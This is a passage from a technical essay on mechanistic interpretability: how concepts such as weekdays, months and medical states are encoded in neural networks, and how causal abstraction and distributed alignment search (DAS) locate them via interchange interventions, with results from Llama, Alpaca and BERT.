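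Setting one coordinate is no better, because the resulting day depends on the starting day. If we set the first coordinate to 0.62 and leave the second alone, Wednesday moves close to Tuesday, but Saturday moves close to Sunday.

Putting both coordinates in one cluster solves this. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace. So although a single axis can't represent the concept, a cluster of two coordinates can after a suitable rotation.

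Their intervention experiments used such a plane. They gave two models 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They moved the part of the activation in the plane to a different day's position on the circle and set the rest to its average. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

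Other concepts form more complicated shapes. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved arrangements for age, temperature and colour in Llama-3.1-8B. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) summarises earlier findings that integers lie on a helix in three mid-sized models, and that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of text on a curved surface. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) points out that such a shape can bend through more dimensions than the concept has. A concept with one degree of freedom may therefore need a fairly large cluster.

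Bhalla and colleagues propose a general model in which an activation is a sum of points, each from one concept's own low-dimensional shape. Single directions are the simplest case. If the subspaces that contain the shapes have more dimensions in total than the network's activation space, the shapes are in superposition, and a concept can be both curved and overlapping with others. They do not claim that real networks fit this model.

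### Does the space between two days mean anything?

Assigning a cluster to a circle still leaves open how to translate the points between the days. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral 7B "very early on Tuesday" lies slightly towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday, which suggests that position on the circle represents continuous time. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also reports a rough match between the curve through the weekday activations of Llama 3.1 8B and the curve through its output probabilities.

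Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea in *Spokes, not a Ring* and found evidence against it. They moved an early activation of Llama-3.1-8B around the weekday circle at a constant speed. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and rapidly between days. The change was smoother when they intervened in a layer close to the output, which may explain why it had earlier seemed continuous.

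The shifts for time of day did appear, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. When the model had to predict the hour of a train's departure, moving up to halfway to the next or previous day on the circle changed its prediction by less than 0.02 hours. Moving equally far along a direction off the circle that is associated with early and late times changed it by one to two hours.

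This is the same kind of gap as in the example of the 900,000 bacteria. The model does not use the point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday as midnight, even though that translation looks natural. The evidence is limited because part of the seven-fold pattern comes from the model's outputs for the weekday names, and weekdays are already discrete. Gupta and colleagues did not test continuous concepts such as colour.

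They also found that the activation's distance from the centre of the plane reflects uncertainty about the day. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stays near one day's angle and moves towards the centre as the odds become more even. At an even split, the average radius is 21 to 27 per cent smaller. Angle and radius are the natural coordinates for a human model with one variable for the day and another for how certain that day is, but no rotation of the plane produces them. A linear solution may still exist outside the plane, because Engels and colleagues found a separate "intensity" direction that accompanies the radius of their circles.

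### Neurons that form clusters for other concepts

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months as ordinary numbers rather than by moving around the circle of months. To work out six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

They showed this by moving activations between different kinds of question. Transferring the relevant part of the activation from "6 + 8 =" to a question about months made the model answer February. Across all such transfers, the model gave the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time for each of months, weekdays and hours. In the other direction, transferring from "six months after August" to an addition problem made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. These transfers worked in over 60 per cent of cases and never produced the name of a month.

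Questions with sums of 3 and 15 led to different numbers, although both sums mean March. The circle of months appears at the end of the question only in layers 22 to 25, after the model does the addition at layer 18.

The addition depends mostly on 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the MLP neurons in that layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in the MLP reduced it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons divide into disjoint clusters, each of which handles the sum's remainder when divided by a particular number, such as 2, 5 or 10. For a sum of 14, these remainders are 0, 4 and 4.

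Feucht and colleagues found some of the best evidence for clusters of neurons in a language model, but the clusters correspond to remainders, not to months or weekdays. They identified 16 neurons for months and 15 for weekdays, all among the 28 used for addition, so at least three must serve both. A high-level model whose variables are remainders might match the clusters, while one with separate variables for the resulting month and weekday would not. Someone who wants to transfer values cannot freely choose the first model, because the human utility function determines which concepts need translating.

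Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that involve addition, so other models may do this differently.

### Codes that no rotation can separate

All the concepts in Llama described so far fit into linear subspaces. Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a counterexample in much smaller networks (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024). They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat up to nine random symbols. After a network reads the last symbol, its state has to contain the whole sequence.

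They first assumed that each position in the sequence has its own linear subspace, and searched for a rotation that would separate these subspaces. They then tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. Finally they tested an "onion" code, in which all positions share the same directions but store their symbols at different scales. The table gives the share of interventions that produced the correct sequence:

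| Numbers in the network's state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| One subspace per pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion code | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The two smallest networks repeat at least 95 per cent of sequences correctly, but the linear interventions almost never work on them. Csordás and colleagues tested whether the search for a rotation can succeed on small networks by running it on a control network of similar size, and it succeeded. The largest network came closest to the clustering rule, storing different positions in different groups of neurons without a rotation.

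In the medical example, an onion code could store both variables in a single neuron as h = T + W/10, so the four states have the values 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1. The sign of h determines T, and subtracting T leaves W/10, so no information is lost. But W is +1 when h is 1.1 or −0.9, and −1 when h is 0.9 or −1.1, so no single threshold on h can separate "well" from "ill". Rotation can't help because h has only one dimension. The code is also sensitive to small errors, since an error of 0.2 in h can change the encoded state from well to ill and change the utility by 6.

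It is unclear how common such codes are in large language models. Elhage and colleagues expected non-linear codes to be generally inefficient, because a network needs several layers to decode them. The results for the larger recurrent networks fit the idea that networks use linear subspaces when they have enough room, but even a large model may lack room for some of its concepts.

Researchers have to make an assumption about this before they look for concepts. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the choice of allowed coordinate changes reflects an assumption about how the network encodes information. A search limited to rotations would find T and W in the 45-degree example, but it would miss W in the onion code even though the network stores it.

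## What survives of the clustering rule when the coordinates are changed?

In the 45-degree example, rotating the axes gives "treated" and "well" their own coordinates. But the square also involves rules and interventions, so renaming the states isn't enough. Geiger and colleagues worked out how to rewrite a whole causal model in new coordinates and then cluster those coordinates. The clustering rule still applies, but to the new coordinates instead of the neurons.

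### Rewriting a model

Let F be the function that applies all of a model's rules at once. It takes a complete state x and returns the values that the rules compute from it, so x solves the model if F(x) = x. Let I be the function that carries out a hard intervention by overwriting the chosen variables. Finally, let φ be an invertible function from the old coordinates to the new ones. The model then translates as follows:

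$$x \mapsto \varphi(x), \qquad F \mapsto \varphi \circ F \circ \varphi^{-1}, \qquad I \mapsto \varphi \circ I \circ \varphi^{-1}$$

The formulas read from right to left. To apply a rule in the new coordinates, we convert the state back to the old ones, apply the original rule, and convert the result. Geiger and colleagues call this a *bijective translation*. The formula for interventions comes from Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*

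A bijective translation φ is always exact. A state x that solves the model after an intervention satisfies I(F(x)) = x. If we rewrite I, F and x in the new coordinates, each φ⁻¹ cancels the φ next to it and the equation still holds. This works for every invertible φ, so exactness alone gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates to another.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small model that outputs 1 only if both of its binary inputs are 1. Its two middle variables, y₁ and y₂, are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The output rule, which checks whether 1.28y₁ + 0.60y₂ equals 2, is hard to interpret. After φ undoes the rotation, the middle variables are copies of the inputs and the rule checks whether y₁ + y₂ equals 2.

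### Setting one concept through two neurons

To undo the 45-degree encoding, we use T = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and W = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. Suppose we want to set W to the value w and hold T fixed. Converting to the new coordinates, overwriting W and converting back gives

$$h_1 \mapsto \frac{h_1+h_2}{2} + \frac{w}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad h_2 \mapsto \frac{h_1+h_2}{2} - \frac{w}{\sqrt{2}}$$

For w = +1, which makes the patient well, the four states change like this:

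| T, W before | h₁, h₂ before | h₁, h₂ after | Change in h₁, h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 1.41, 0 | 1.41, 0 | none |
| +1, −1 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41, 0 | +1.41, −1.41 |
| −1, +1 | 0, −1.41 | 0, −1.41 | none |
| −1, −1 | −1.41, 0 | 0, −1.41 | +1.41, −1.41 |

The intervention do(W = +1) is a hard intervention on the new coordinates but not on the neurons. A hard intervention on the first neuron would give h₁ the same value in every row. Here h₁ ends at 1.41 for treated patients and at 0 for untreated ones, and how much it changes depends on whether the patient was already well.

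Geiger and colleagues therefore needed a wider notion of intervention. They define an *interventional* as a function that computes new rules for a model from its old ones. Almost any edit to a model is an interventional, so they single out sets that behave like hard interventions in two ways. Setting two different variables gives the same result in either order, and setting the same variable twice leaves only the second setting. Setting T and W through the rotated coordinates meets both conditions. An interventional that flips W between well and ill fails the second, because flipping twice restores the original value.

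### Distributed abstraction

A high-level model H is a *distributed abstraction* of a low-level model L if there is an alignment map φ such that H is a constructive abstraction of the translated model φ(L). The state map then has two steps:

$$\tau(h) = (\tau_1(z_1), \dots, \tau_n(z_n)), \qquad \text{where } (z_1, \dots, z_{n+1}) = \varphi(h)$$

In the example, z₁ is the first rotated coordinate and z₂ is the second. The functions τ₁ and τ₂ can take the sign, since real neurons rarely output exactly +1 or −1.

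All the loss of detail happens in the second step. Geiger and colleagues prove that any clustering amounts to dropping some variables, merging others into groups, and then merging values. The alignment map does none of these. If a transferred utility does not depend on kidney damage, that is because the second step put that coordinate in the unused cluster or merged its values.

Interchange interventions also work in the new coordinates. The intervention applies φ to both activations, makes the swap, and applies φ⁻¹ to the result. Suppose the first patient is treated and well, with neurons (1.41, 0), and the second is untreated and ill, with neurons (−1.41, 0). Moving W from the second run to the first gives (0, 1.41), which represents a treated patient who is still ill. Swapping neurons cannot produce this state, because swapping h₁ changes both concepts and swapping h₂, which is zero in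 both runs, changes nothing.

The three main formulations of distributed abstraction differ in which alignment maps they allow. Geiger and colleagues' formulation is the most permissive. Their φ can be any invertible function between the complete states of two sets of variables, even if the sets differ in size. One of their examples uses interventionals that fix a single decimal digit of an integer, so that each digit acts as a separate variable. One could similarly split the onion code h = T + W/10 into a variable for T and another for W.

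Sutter and colleagues require a separate invertible map for each layer, with as many new coordinates as the layer has neurons. A layer with a single neuron therefore has only one coordinate, and the onion code can't be split unless the layer has a spare neuron. Keeping the layers separate also preserves the order of the computation, which affects which high-level models can fit. If T and W are in the same layer, setting T leaves W unchanged, so the matching high-level model must compute each directly from the patient's record. To match the human model, in which W copies T, the network would have to compute T in an earlier layer than W.

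*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) gives a third version, called iso-constructive abstraction. Here φ must keep the model's inputs separate from its other variables, and the translated model must have no causal loops before or after any allowed intervention.

This last condition excludes maps that Geiger and colleagues would accept. Suppose T has the constant value t, W copies T, and both can be any real number. If we switch to the sum s = T + W and the difference r = T − W, the rules become

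$$s = t + \frac{s+r}{2}, \qquad r = t - \frac{s+r}{2}$$

Now s and r each depend on both s and r. The equations still have exactly one solution, s = 2t and r = 0, which correctly translates T = W = t. So the translation is exact, but it doesn't determine which variable comes first. Lorenz and Tull exclude it because it contains a loop, and Sutter and colleagues exclude it if T and W are in different layers.

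Sutter and colleagues define a distributed abstraction as a strong abstraction whose state map has the two-step form. Taken literally, this definition would exclude the 45-degree network, because no hard intervention on its neurons sets W alone. They evidently mean to count interventions on the new coordinates, which they describe just before the definition.

Lorenz and Tull define a distributed do-intervention as a hard intervention on the new coordinates, translated back to the old ones. They prove that an iso-constructive abstraction is strong if distributed do-interventions count as interventions. Beckers and Halpern's conjecture is about hard interventions on the original variables, so this result isn't a counterexample to it.

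### Exact but no longer constructive

Zaghw and colleagues give a simple example of a change of coordinates that preserves exactness but destroys the clusters. Two binary variables, x₁ and x₂, each represent one concept. The new coordinates are y₁ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and y₂ = x₂, where ⊕ (exclusive or, XOR) gives 1 if its inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. If x₁ is treatment and x₂ is recovery, y₁ records whether the two differ. The last column of the table shows what happens to the new coordinates when someone sets x₁ to 0:

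| x₁, x₂ | y₁, y₂ | y₁, y₂ after do(x₁ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the new coordinates, the intervention copies y₂ into y₁. This is not a hard intervention, because y₁ ends up with different values in different rows. The clusters for the two concepts must also overlap, because recovery is y₂ and treatment is y₁ ⊕ y₂.

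The translation remains exact for the translated interventions, and a utility computed through it gives every state the same value as before. But locality is lost, because no coordinate or group of coordinates belongs to treatment alone.

The example also works in reverse, because this XOR map is its own inverse. If a low-level model's variables are y₁ and y₂, treatment and recovery have separate clusters only after the same map changes the coordinates, so the abstraction is distributed but not constructive.

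### Which changes are always safe?

Zaghw and colleagues also identify exactly which coordinate changes preserve every constructive abstraction built on a given set of clusters. They are the maps of the form

$$\varphi = \sigma \circ D$$

Here D applies an invertible function to each cluster separately, and then σ permutes the coordinates. The permutation must be *compatible*, meaning that it moves a coordinate only to a position with the same set of possible values. Each concept's cluster moves with its coordinates, so the clusters can end up interleaved.

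The functions inside D can be as non-linear as we like. For example, if the plane containing the circle of weekdays is one cluster, we can rotate, stretch or invertibly bend that plane without affecting any abstraction that assigns the whole plane to the day.

One direction of the proof is straightforward. To read a concept after such a change, we find where its cluster moved, undo the permutation and D, and apply the old function. To set the concept, we convert the old fixed value with the same functions, which gives another fixed value. So the concept still has its own cluster, and setting it is still a hard intervention.

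For the other direction, Zaghw and colleagues use the most detailed abstraction, in which each high-level variable is the complete value of one cluster. If this abstraction survives, each old cluster's value must be computable from its moved cluster alone. The computation must also be invertible, since otherwise φ⁻¹ would send two different states to the same state. So φ only changes coordinates within clusters and permutes the clusters, which means it has the form σ ∘ D.

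The theorem assumes deterministic models and an exact abstraction, and it covers only interventions that fix whole clusters. It also takes the clusters as given, so it doesn't help anyone find them.

A map outside this class must break at least one abstraction, but a particular coarser abstraction may ignore the details that the map mixes. In Zaghw and colleagues' example, four binary variables form the clusters {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄}, and the concepts are x₁ ⊕ x₂ and x₃ ⊕ x₄. The map

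$$(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4) \mapsto (x_1 \oplus x_3,\; x_2 \oplus x_3,\; x_3,\; x_4)$$

mixes x₃ into the first cluster. But it changes x₁ and x₂ together, so whether they differ stays the same. The first concept is y₁ ⊕ y₂ in the new coordinates, and the second is y₃ ⊕ y₄, so each can still be read from its own cluster.

Zaghw and colleagues conclude that the map preserves this abstraction, but they check only how the concepts are read, not how they are set. Fixing x₁ and x₂ at 0 translates to setting y₁ and y₂ to the value of y₃. The pair becomes (0, 0) or (1, 1), both of which give the concept the correct value, but this isn't a hard intervention on the cluster because the values depend on y₃.

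If every intervention on a whole cluster must translate to a hard intervention on the corresponding new cluster, then fixing the old cluster must fix the new one whatever the rest of the state is. The new cluster therefore depends only on the old one, so no map outside the class preserves any abstraction. The exception holds only if we accept a less strict way of setting concepts.

That may be acceptable for transferring values, because a person's utility function depends only on certain concepts, and only those have to survive, not every possible abstraction on the same clusters. But anyone who doesn't yet know which concepts matter has good reason to stay inside the class.

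### Moving an edit between networks

Zaghw and colleagues also tested whether an intervention on a concept can move from one trained network to another. They generated artificial data from four independent random numbers, s₁, u₁, s₂ and u₂, which they combined non-linearly into observations of ten numbers each. The high-level model contained only s₁ and s₂. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct their input, to encode each observation as two clusters of two numbers. The networks decoded each cluster separately and added the results.

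They trained one reference network and ten others, and kept only the networks whose reconstruction error was at most 1 per cent of the variance in the data. The reference network and four of the others met this limit. The remaining six had errors of about 10 per cent.

Training did not determine which cluster would represent which concept, or how. Zaghw and colleagues used labelled examples to match the reference network's clusters to s₁ and s₂. They then fitted maps from its clusters to those of every other network, using unlabelled observations that both networks had encoded. The maps' error was 0.2 to 0.6 per cent of the variance with the correct pairing of clusters and near 100 per cent with the wrong pairing, which is no better than always guessing the average.

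To set a concept, they changed one cluster in the reference network and used the fitted map to transfer the new value. They compared the decoded result with the true observation in which only that concept had changed. Each figure in the two right-hand columns is an average over 5,000 interventions:

| Network | Reconstruction error | Error after setting s₁ | Error after setting s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
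| Reference | 0.73% | 0.74% | 0.74% |
| Four others | 0.78–0.79% | 0.93–1.19% | 1.03–1.10% |

So transferring an edit added little to the error the networks already made. But the conditions were favourable, because the networks' structure matched the way the data were generated and the analysis left out the six networks that reconstructed poorly. The four numbers were also independent, so neither concept had any effect on the other. The experiment therefore tested whether one concept could be set without changing the other, but not whether setting a concept would have the right effects on concepts that depend on it.

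The abstraction doesn't determine how to carry out an edit either. Many values of a cluster correspond to the same s₁, because the cluster also represents u₁. Zaghw and colleagues chose the value closest to the current one, and the low error shows that this left u₁ nearly unchanged. An AI might choose a different value, as with the room heated in one corner.

### From neurons to arbitrary coordinates

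The usual families of alignment maps form a sequence in which each includes the one before:

| Alignment map | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Identity | Concepts in separate groups of neurons |
| Permutation | The same, with the neurons in a different order |
| Rotation | Concepts in perpendicular subspaces, as in the 45-degree example |
| Invertible linear map | Concepts in independent subspaces at any angle |
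| Any invertible map | Non-linear codes, as in the XOR example |

Permutations add nothing, because a cluster can already be any group of neurons. Swapping two axes is a reflection, but researchers usually count reflections as rotations here. Sutter and colleagues note that including them doesn't make the maps more powerful. In their experiments they use the identity, rotations and non-linear maps built from reversible neural networks.

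The step from rotations to other linear maps is easy to overlook. Suppose a network represents T along the direction (1, 0) and W along (0.5, 0.87), which is 60 degrees away. The neurons are then h₁ = T + 0.5W and h₂ = 0.87W. The sign of h₁ always matches T and the sign of h₂ always matches W, so the neurons look like good clusters for reading the concepts.

To set W without changing T, however, we must change both neurons. For a treated patient who is ill, (h₁, h₂) = (0.5, −0.87). If we change only h₂, to 0.87, W becomes +1, but T = h₁ − 0.58h₂ falls from 1 to 0, halfway between treated and untreated. To keep T at 1, we must also raise h₁ to 1.5.

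This is because W's reading and writing directions differ. We measure W along h₂ alone, but changing it moves the activation along (0.5, 0.87). The two directions are always the same in a rotated coordinate system, but they can differ under a general linear map.

A map's position in the sequence doesn't show how much it changes the clusters. Zaghw and colleagues' theorem implies that a complicated non-linear map can be harmless if it stays within clusters, while a simple rotation that mixes them can change which concepts have clusters at all. But the later families give researchers more freedom to mix coordinates until some clusters fit. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm can be made to fit any network if the maps only have to be invertible.

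Overcomplete dictionaries, which describe an activation with more coordinates than it has dimensions, don't belong anywhere in the sequence. In the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, the readings always add up to zero, so we can't change one while holding the other two fixed. The amounts of each direction that we add together don't work as coordinates either, because adding equal amounts of all three gives the same activation as adding none. Neither choice of coordinates gives an invertible φ.

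Geiger and colleagues mention sparse autoencoders as a source of the overlapping features their theory is meant to cover, but an overcomplete dictionary doesn't satisfy their definition of a bijective translation. Zaghw and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the autoencoder's outputs as the low-level variables. However, their theorem assumes that these variables can take any combination of values, and some combinations may not correspond to any activation of the network.

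The dictionary's coordinates can sometimes be recovered from the activation if we consider only states in which few concepts are present. But in the plane, this means allowing only one concept at a time, which rules out a patient who is both treated and well.

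## How is a rotated alignment found, and how well does it fit?

We knew the rotation in advance in the 45-degree example, but we don't know it for a trained network. For a layer with 4,096 neurons, the rotation is a matrix of 16.8 million numbers. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the rotation from the results of interchange interventions.

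### One swap with numbers

Their running example closely resembles the 20-degree model that illustrated bijective translations. Two neurons hold the rotated inputs:

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The proposed high-level model copies the inputs into two variables, V₁ and V₂, and outputs "true" if both are 1.

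An interchange intervention needs two inputs, for example (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If the high-level model runs on the base but V₁ takes its value from the source, both variables are 1 and the output is "true". If the network stores V₁ in its first neuron, copying that neuron's value from the source should have the same effect.

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
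| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |
| Base with the source's first neuron | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | false |
| Base with the source's first rotated coordinate | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

The neuron swap gives the wrong answer. Rotating both activations back by 20 degrees turns them into (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), which is (0.60, 1.28) in neuron coordinates. With these values, the network outputs "true", as predicted.

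Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. Four inputs make 16 pairs of base and source. The rotated coordinate passes on all 16, so its IIA for V₁ is 100 per cent. The first neuron passes on 15, or 94 per cent, but a network that always answered "false" would score 75 per cent, because "false" is the correct answer for 12 of the pairs.

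A perfect IIA doesn't determine the rotation exactly, either. In this example, any angle from 14 to 23 degrees passes all 16 tests for V₁.

### The search

DAS turns this kind of test into a training method:

1. State a high-level model and choose the variable to look for.
2. Choose a site, such as one layer of the network, and the number of dimensions k that the variable may occupy.
3. Start with a random orthogonal matrix R. The first k coordinates after multiplying by R are the candidate cluster.
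4. Run the network on a base and a source input, and multiply both activations at the site by R.
5. Replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the network finish its computation.
6. Compare the output with the high-level model's prediction for the same swap.
7. Adjust R to reduce the error, leaving the network's own weights unchanged, and repeat with new pairs.

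Steps 4 and 5 replace the base activation h_b with

$$h' = R^{-1}\big(m \circ R h_s + (1-m) \circ R h_b\big)$$

Here h_s is the source activation, ∘ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and m is 1 for the first k coordinates and 0 for the rest.

IIA can't guide step 7, because a small change to R usually changes none of the answers. DAS instead uses cross-entropy, an error that falls as the network gives more probability to the predicted output. In the example, tilting the swapped direction from 0 to 10 to 20 degrees raises h₁ + h₂ from 1.54 to 1.74 to 1.88, so cross-entropy can guide the search before the answer changes. The search can still get stuck in a local optimum, so Geiger and colleagues ran it three times and kept the best result.

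DAS tests whether certain swaps on certain pairs of inputs have the predicted effect on the output. The researcher supplies the high-level model, the site and the size of the subspace. If the IIA is low, the network may not use the proposed variable, or may store it in another layer, in more dimensions or in a non-linear code.

A high IIA doesn't give us a complete state map. DAS finds the cluster for a concept but not the function that reads the concept's value from it. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) makes the similar point, about interventions in general, that knowing how to change a concept is different from having a map from neural states to its values. To transfer a utility, someone would have to label the cluster's contents, perhaps by recording them for patients known to be well or ill. Interchange interventions also insert only contents that occur on some real input, so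 they don't test how to read anything in between, such as the 900,000 bacteria in the medical example.

### The first demonstration

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on *hierarchical equality*, a reasoning task from psychology. The input is four objects, and the correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. Geiger and colleagues trained small networks with three layers of 16 or 32 neurons, which answered perfectly even for objects that did not appear in training.

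They compared three high-level models. One computes whether each pair matches, another computes this only for the left pair, and the last just stores the identity of the first object and leaves all the work to the final step. All three always give the right answer, so only interventions can tell them apart. The table shows the best IIA in per cent, where guessing would give about 50:

| High-level variables | Rotation, layer 1 | Rotation, layer 2 | Rotation, layer 3 | Neighbouring neurons, layer 1 | Neurons closest to the rotation, layer 1 |
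|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 100 | 67 | 53 | 60 | 73 |
| Left equality | 99 | 65 | 50 | 64 | 60 |
| First object | 52 | 55 | 52 | 50 | 46 |

The results suggest that the network computes both equalities in its first layer and spreads them over many neurons. In the 16-neuron version, IIA rose with the number of dimensions given to each equality, from 88 per cent with one to 97 per cent with two and 100 per cent with eight, when the two equalities together filled the whole layer.

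The comparison with neurons is weaker than it looks. One neuron baseline considered only groups of neighbouring neurons, although the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. The other assigned neurons by rounding the learned rotation to the nearest unrotated alignment. For both equalities, this scored 73 per cent, more than the best group of neighbours, so the first baseline had not found the best neuron clusters. Geiger and colleagues did not try all of the roughly 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32.

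To test what the aligned subspaces stored, they trained a second rotation within the subspace for left equality. It could not isolate the identity of the first object (51 per cent IIA), so the network seems to store the relation itself. They also trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. DAS found a subspace with a perfect IIA for whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". But a second rotation within that subspace could isolate the identity of a single word with an IIA of up to 98 per cent, so the subspace held the two words rather than a judgement about them.

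The same could happen with the medical concepts. A subspace might pass every swap test for "well" even if it holds only the chart entries that later layers use to compute whether the patient is well.

As a check, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks. It had no success with small networks, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Sutter and colleagues later used the equality task to test non-linear maps.

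### From small networks to Alpaca

DAS needs the number of dimensions in advance, and trying every size is impractical in a large model. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size during training. The entries of m start as fractions that change gradually around a learned boundary. The boundary sharpens during training until the intervention swaps each coordinate completely or not at all.

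They applied it to Alpaca, a 2023 language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if a price lay between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and it answered correctly 85 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

| What the algorithm stores | Best IIA (%) | IIA with a random rotation (%) |
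|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90 | about 50 |
| That, and whether it is below the upper limit | 86 | about 50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 70 | about 60 |
| Both limits as a single variable | 72 | about 60 |

Alpaca appears to check the price against the limits instead of measuring its distance from the midpoint. Each variable needed only 5 to 10 per cent of the layer's 4,096 dimensions.

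The best evidence for a rotated alignment is an IIA that stays high when the task changes but the rotation is fixed, which is much more convincing than a high IIA on the training task alone. A rotation learned for prices between 5.49 and 8.49 dollars had an IIA of 94 per cent on those prices and 95 per cent on prices between 2.51 and 5.51 dollars. For the algorithm with both checks, the IIA was still 83 per cent when irrelevant text came before the prompt, or when the answers were "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". In an untrained model of the same design, Boundless DAS reached an IIA of at most 69 per cent, about the same as always giving the most common answer, and the IIA fell to zero in the transfer tests.

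Wu and colleagues used random rotations as their baseline, so the experiment doesn't show whether a group of neurons would have done as well.

### Neurons and rotations on the same tasks

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared the two directly. Apart from DAS, they tried neurons, principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) and the features of sparse autoencoders. For each of these, they learned a mask that selects the coordinates with the highest IIA. They also tried swapping the whole activation. The table shows the IIA in the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent:

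| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | Sparse autoencoder | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, simple multiple choice | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Answer, science questions | 99 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Position of answer, simple multiple choice | 91 | 73 | 74 | 65 | 68 |
| Position of answer, science questions | 84 | 82 | 83 | 67 | 72 |
| Continent of a city | 83 | 80 | 74 | 72 | 62 |
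| Country of a city | 64 | 59 | 54 | 57 | 53 |
| Language of a city | 70 | 64 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Carry in addition | 65 | 58 | 56 | 55 | 45 |

Rotation makes no difference for the final answer. Late in the network, the activation at the last word of the prompt already contains the answer, so copying the whole activation copies the answer.

DAS does help with variables from the middle of a computation, such as the position of the correct choice in the list. Mueller and colleagues tested three language models on these tasks and reported eleven results for answer positions and city attributes. DAS beats neurons in all eleven, by 1 to 18 percentage points and by 7 on average. If we average over all layers instead of taking the best one, the gain is 9 points. Principal components and sparse autoencoders were generally no better than neurons.

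The neurons in these tests are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Neuron clusters might therefore fit better inside the MLP layers, where Feucht and colleagues found some.

The city questions come closest to testing locality. If we copy the continent from Tokyo to Paris, Llama should place Paris in Asia but still name France as its country. Half of the tests check that the chosen attribute changes, and the other half check that a different attribute stays the same. Swapping the whole activation does poorly because it changes every attribute. Even with DAS, between 17 and 36 per cent of the swaps fail. Some of these failures may occur because the high-level model treats country and continent as independent, although the country determines the continent.

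DAS sometimes scores lower than a selection of neurons. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, for example, DAS scores 94 per cent for the answer to science questions, while neurons score 99. A rotated alignment can also pick out any cluster of neurons, so in such cases DAS can't have found the best one. It may have used the wrong number of dimensions, stopped at a local optimum, or overfitted its training pairs.

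Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one team improved on these scores by adding non-linear functions to DAS. In Llama, the IIA for a city's country rose from 64 to as much as 79 per cent. In one of the team's two methods, the extra functions operate only during training, so the gain may come partly from a better search. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible maps may learn a variable themselves instead of finding it in the network.

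### The carry that rotation didn't find

To add 17 and 25 by the school method, we add 7 and 5, write down 2 and carry 1. Mueller and colleagues looked for this carry in Llama-3.1-8B. If we replace the carry with its value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

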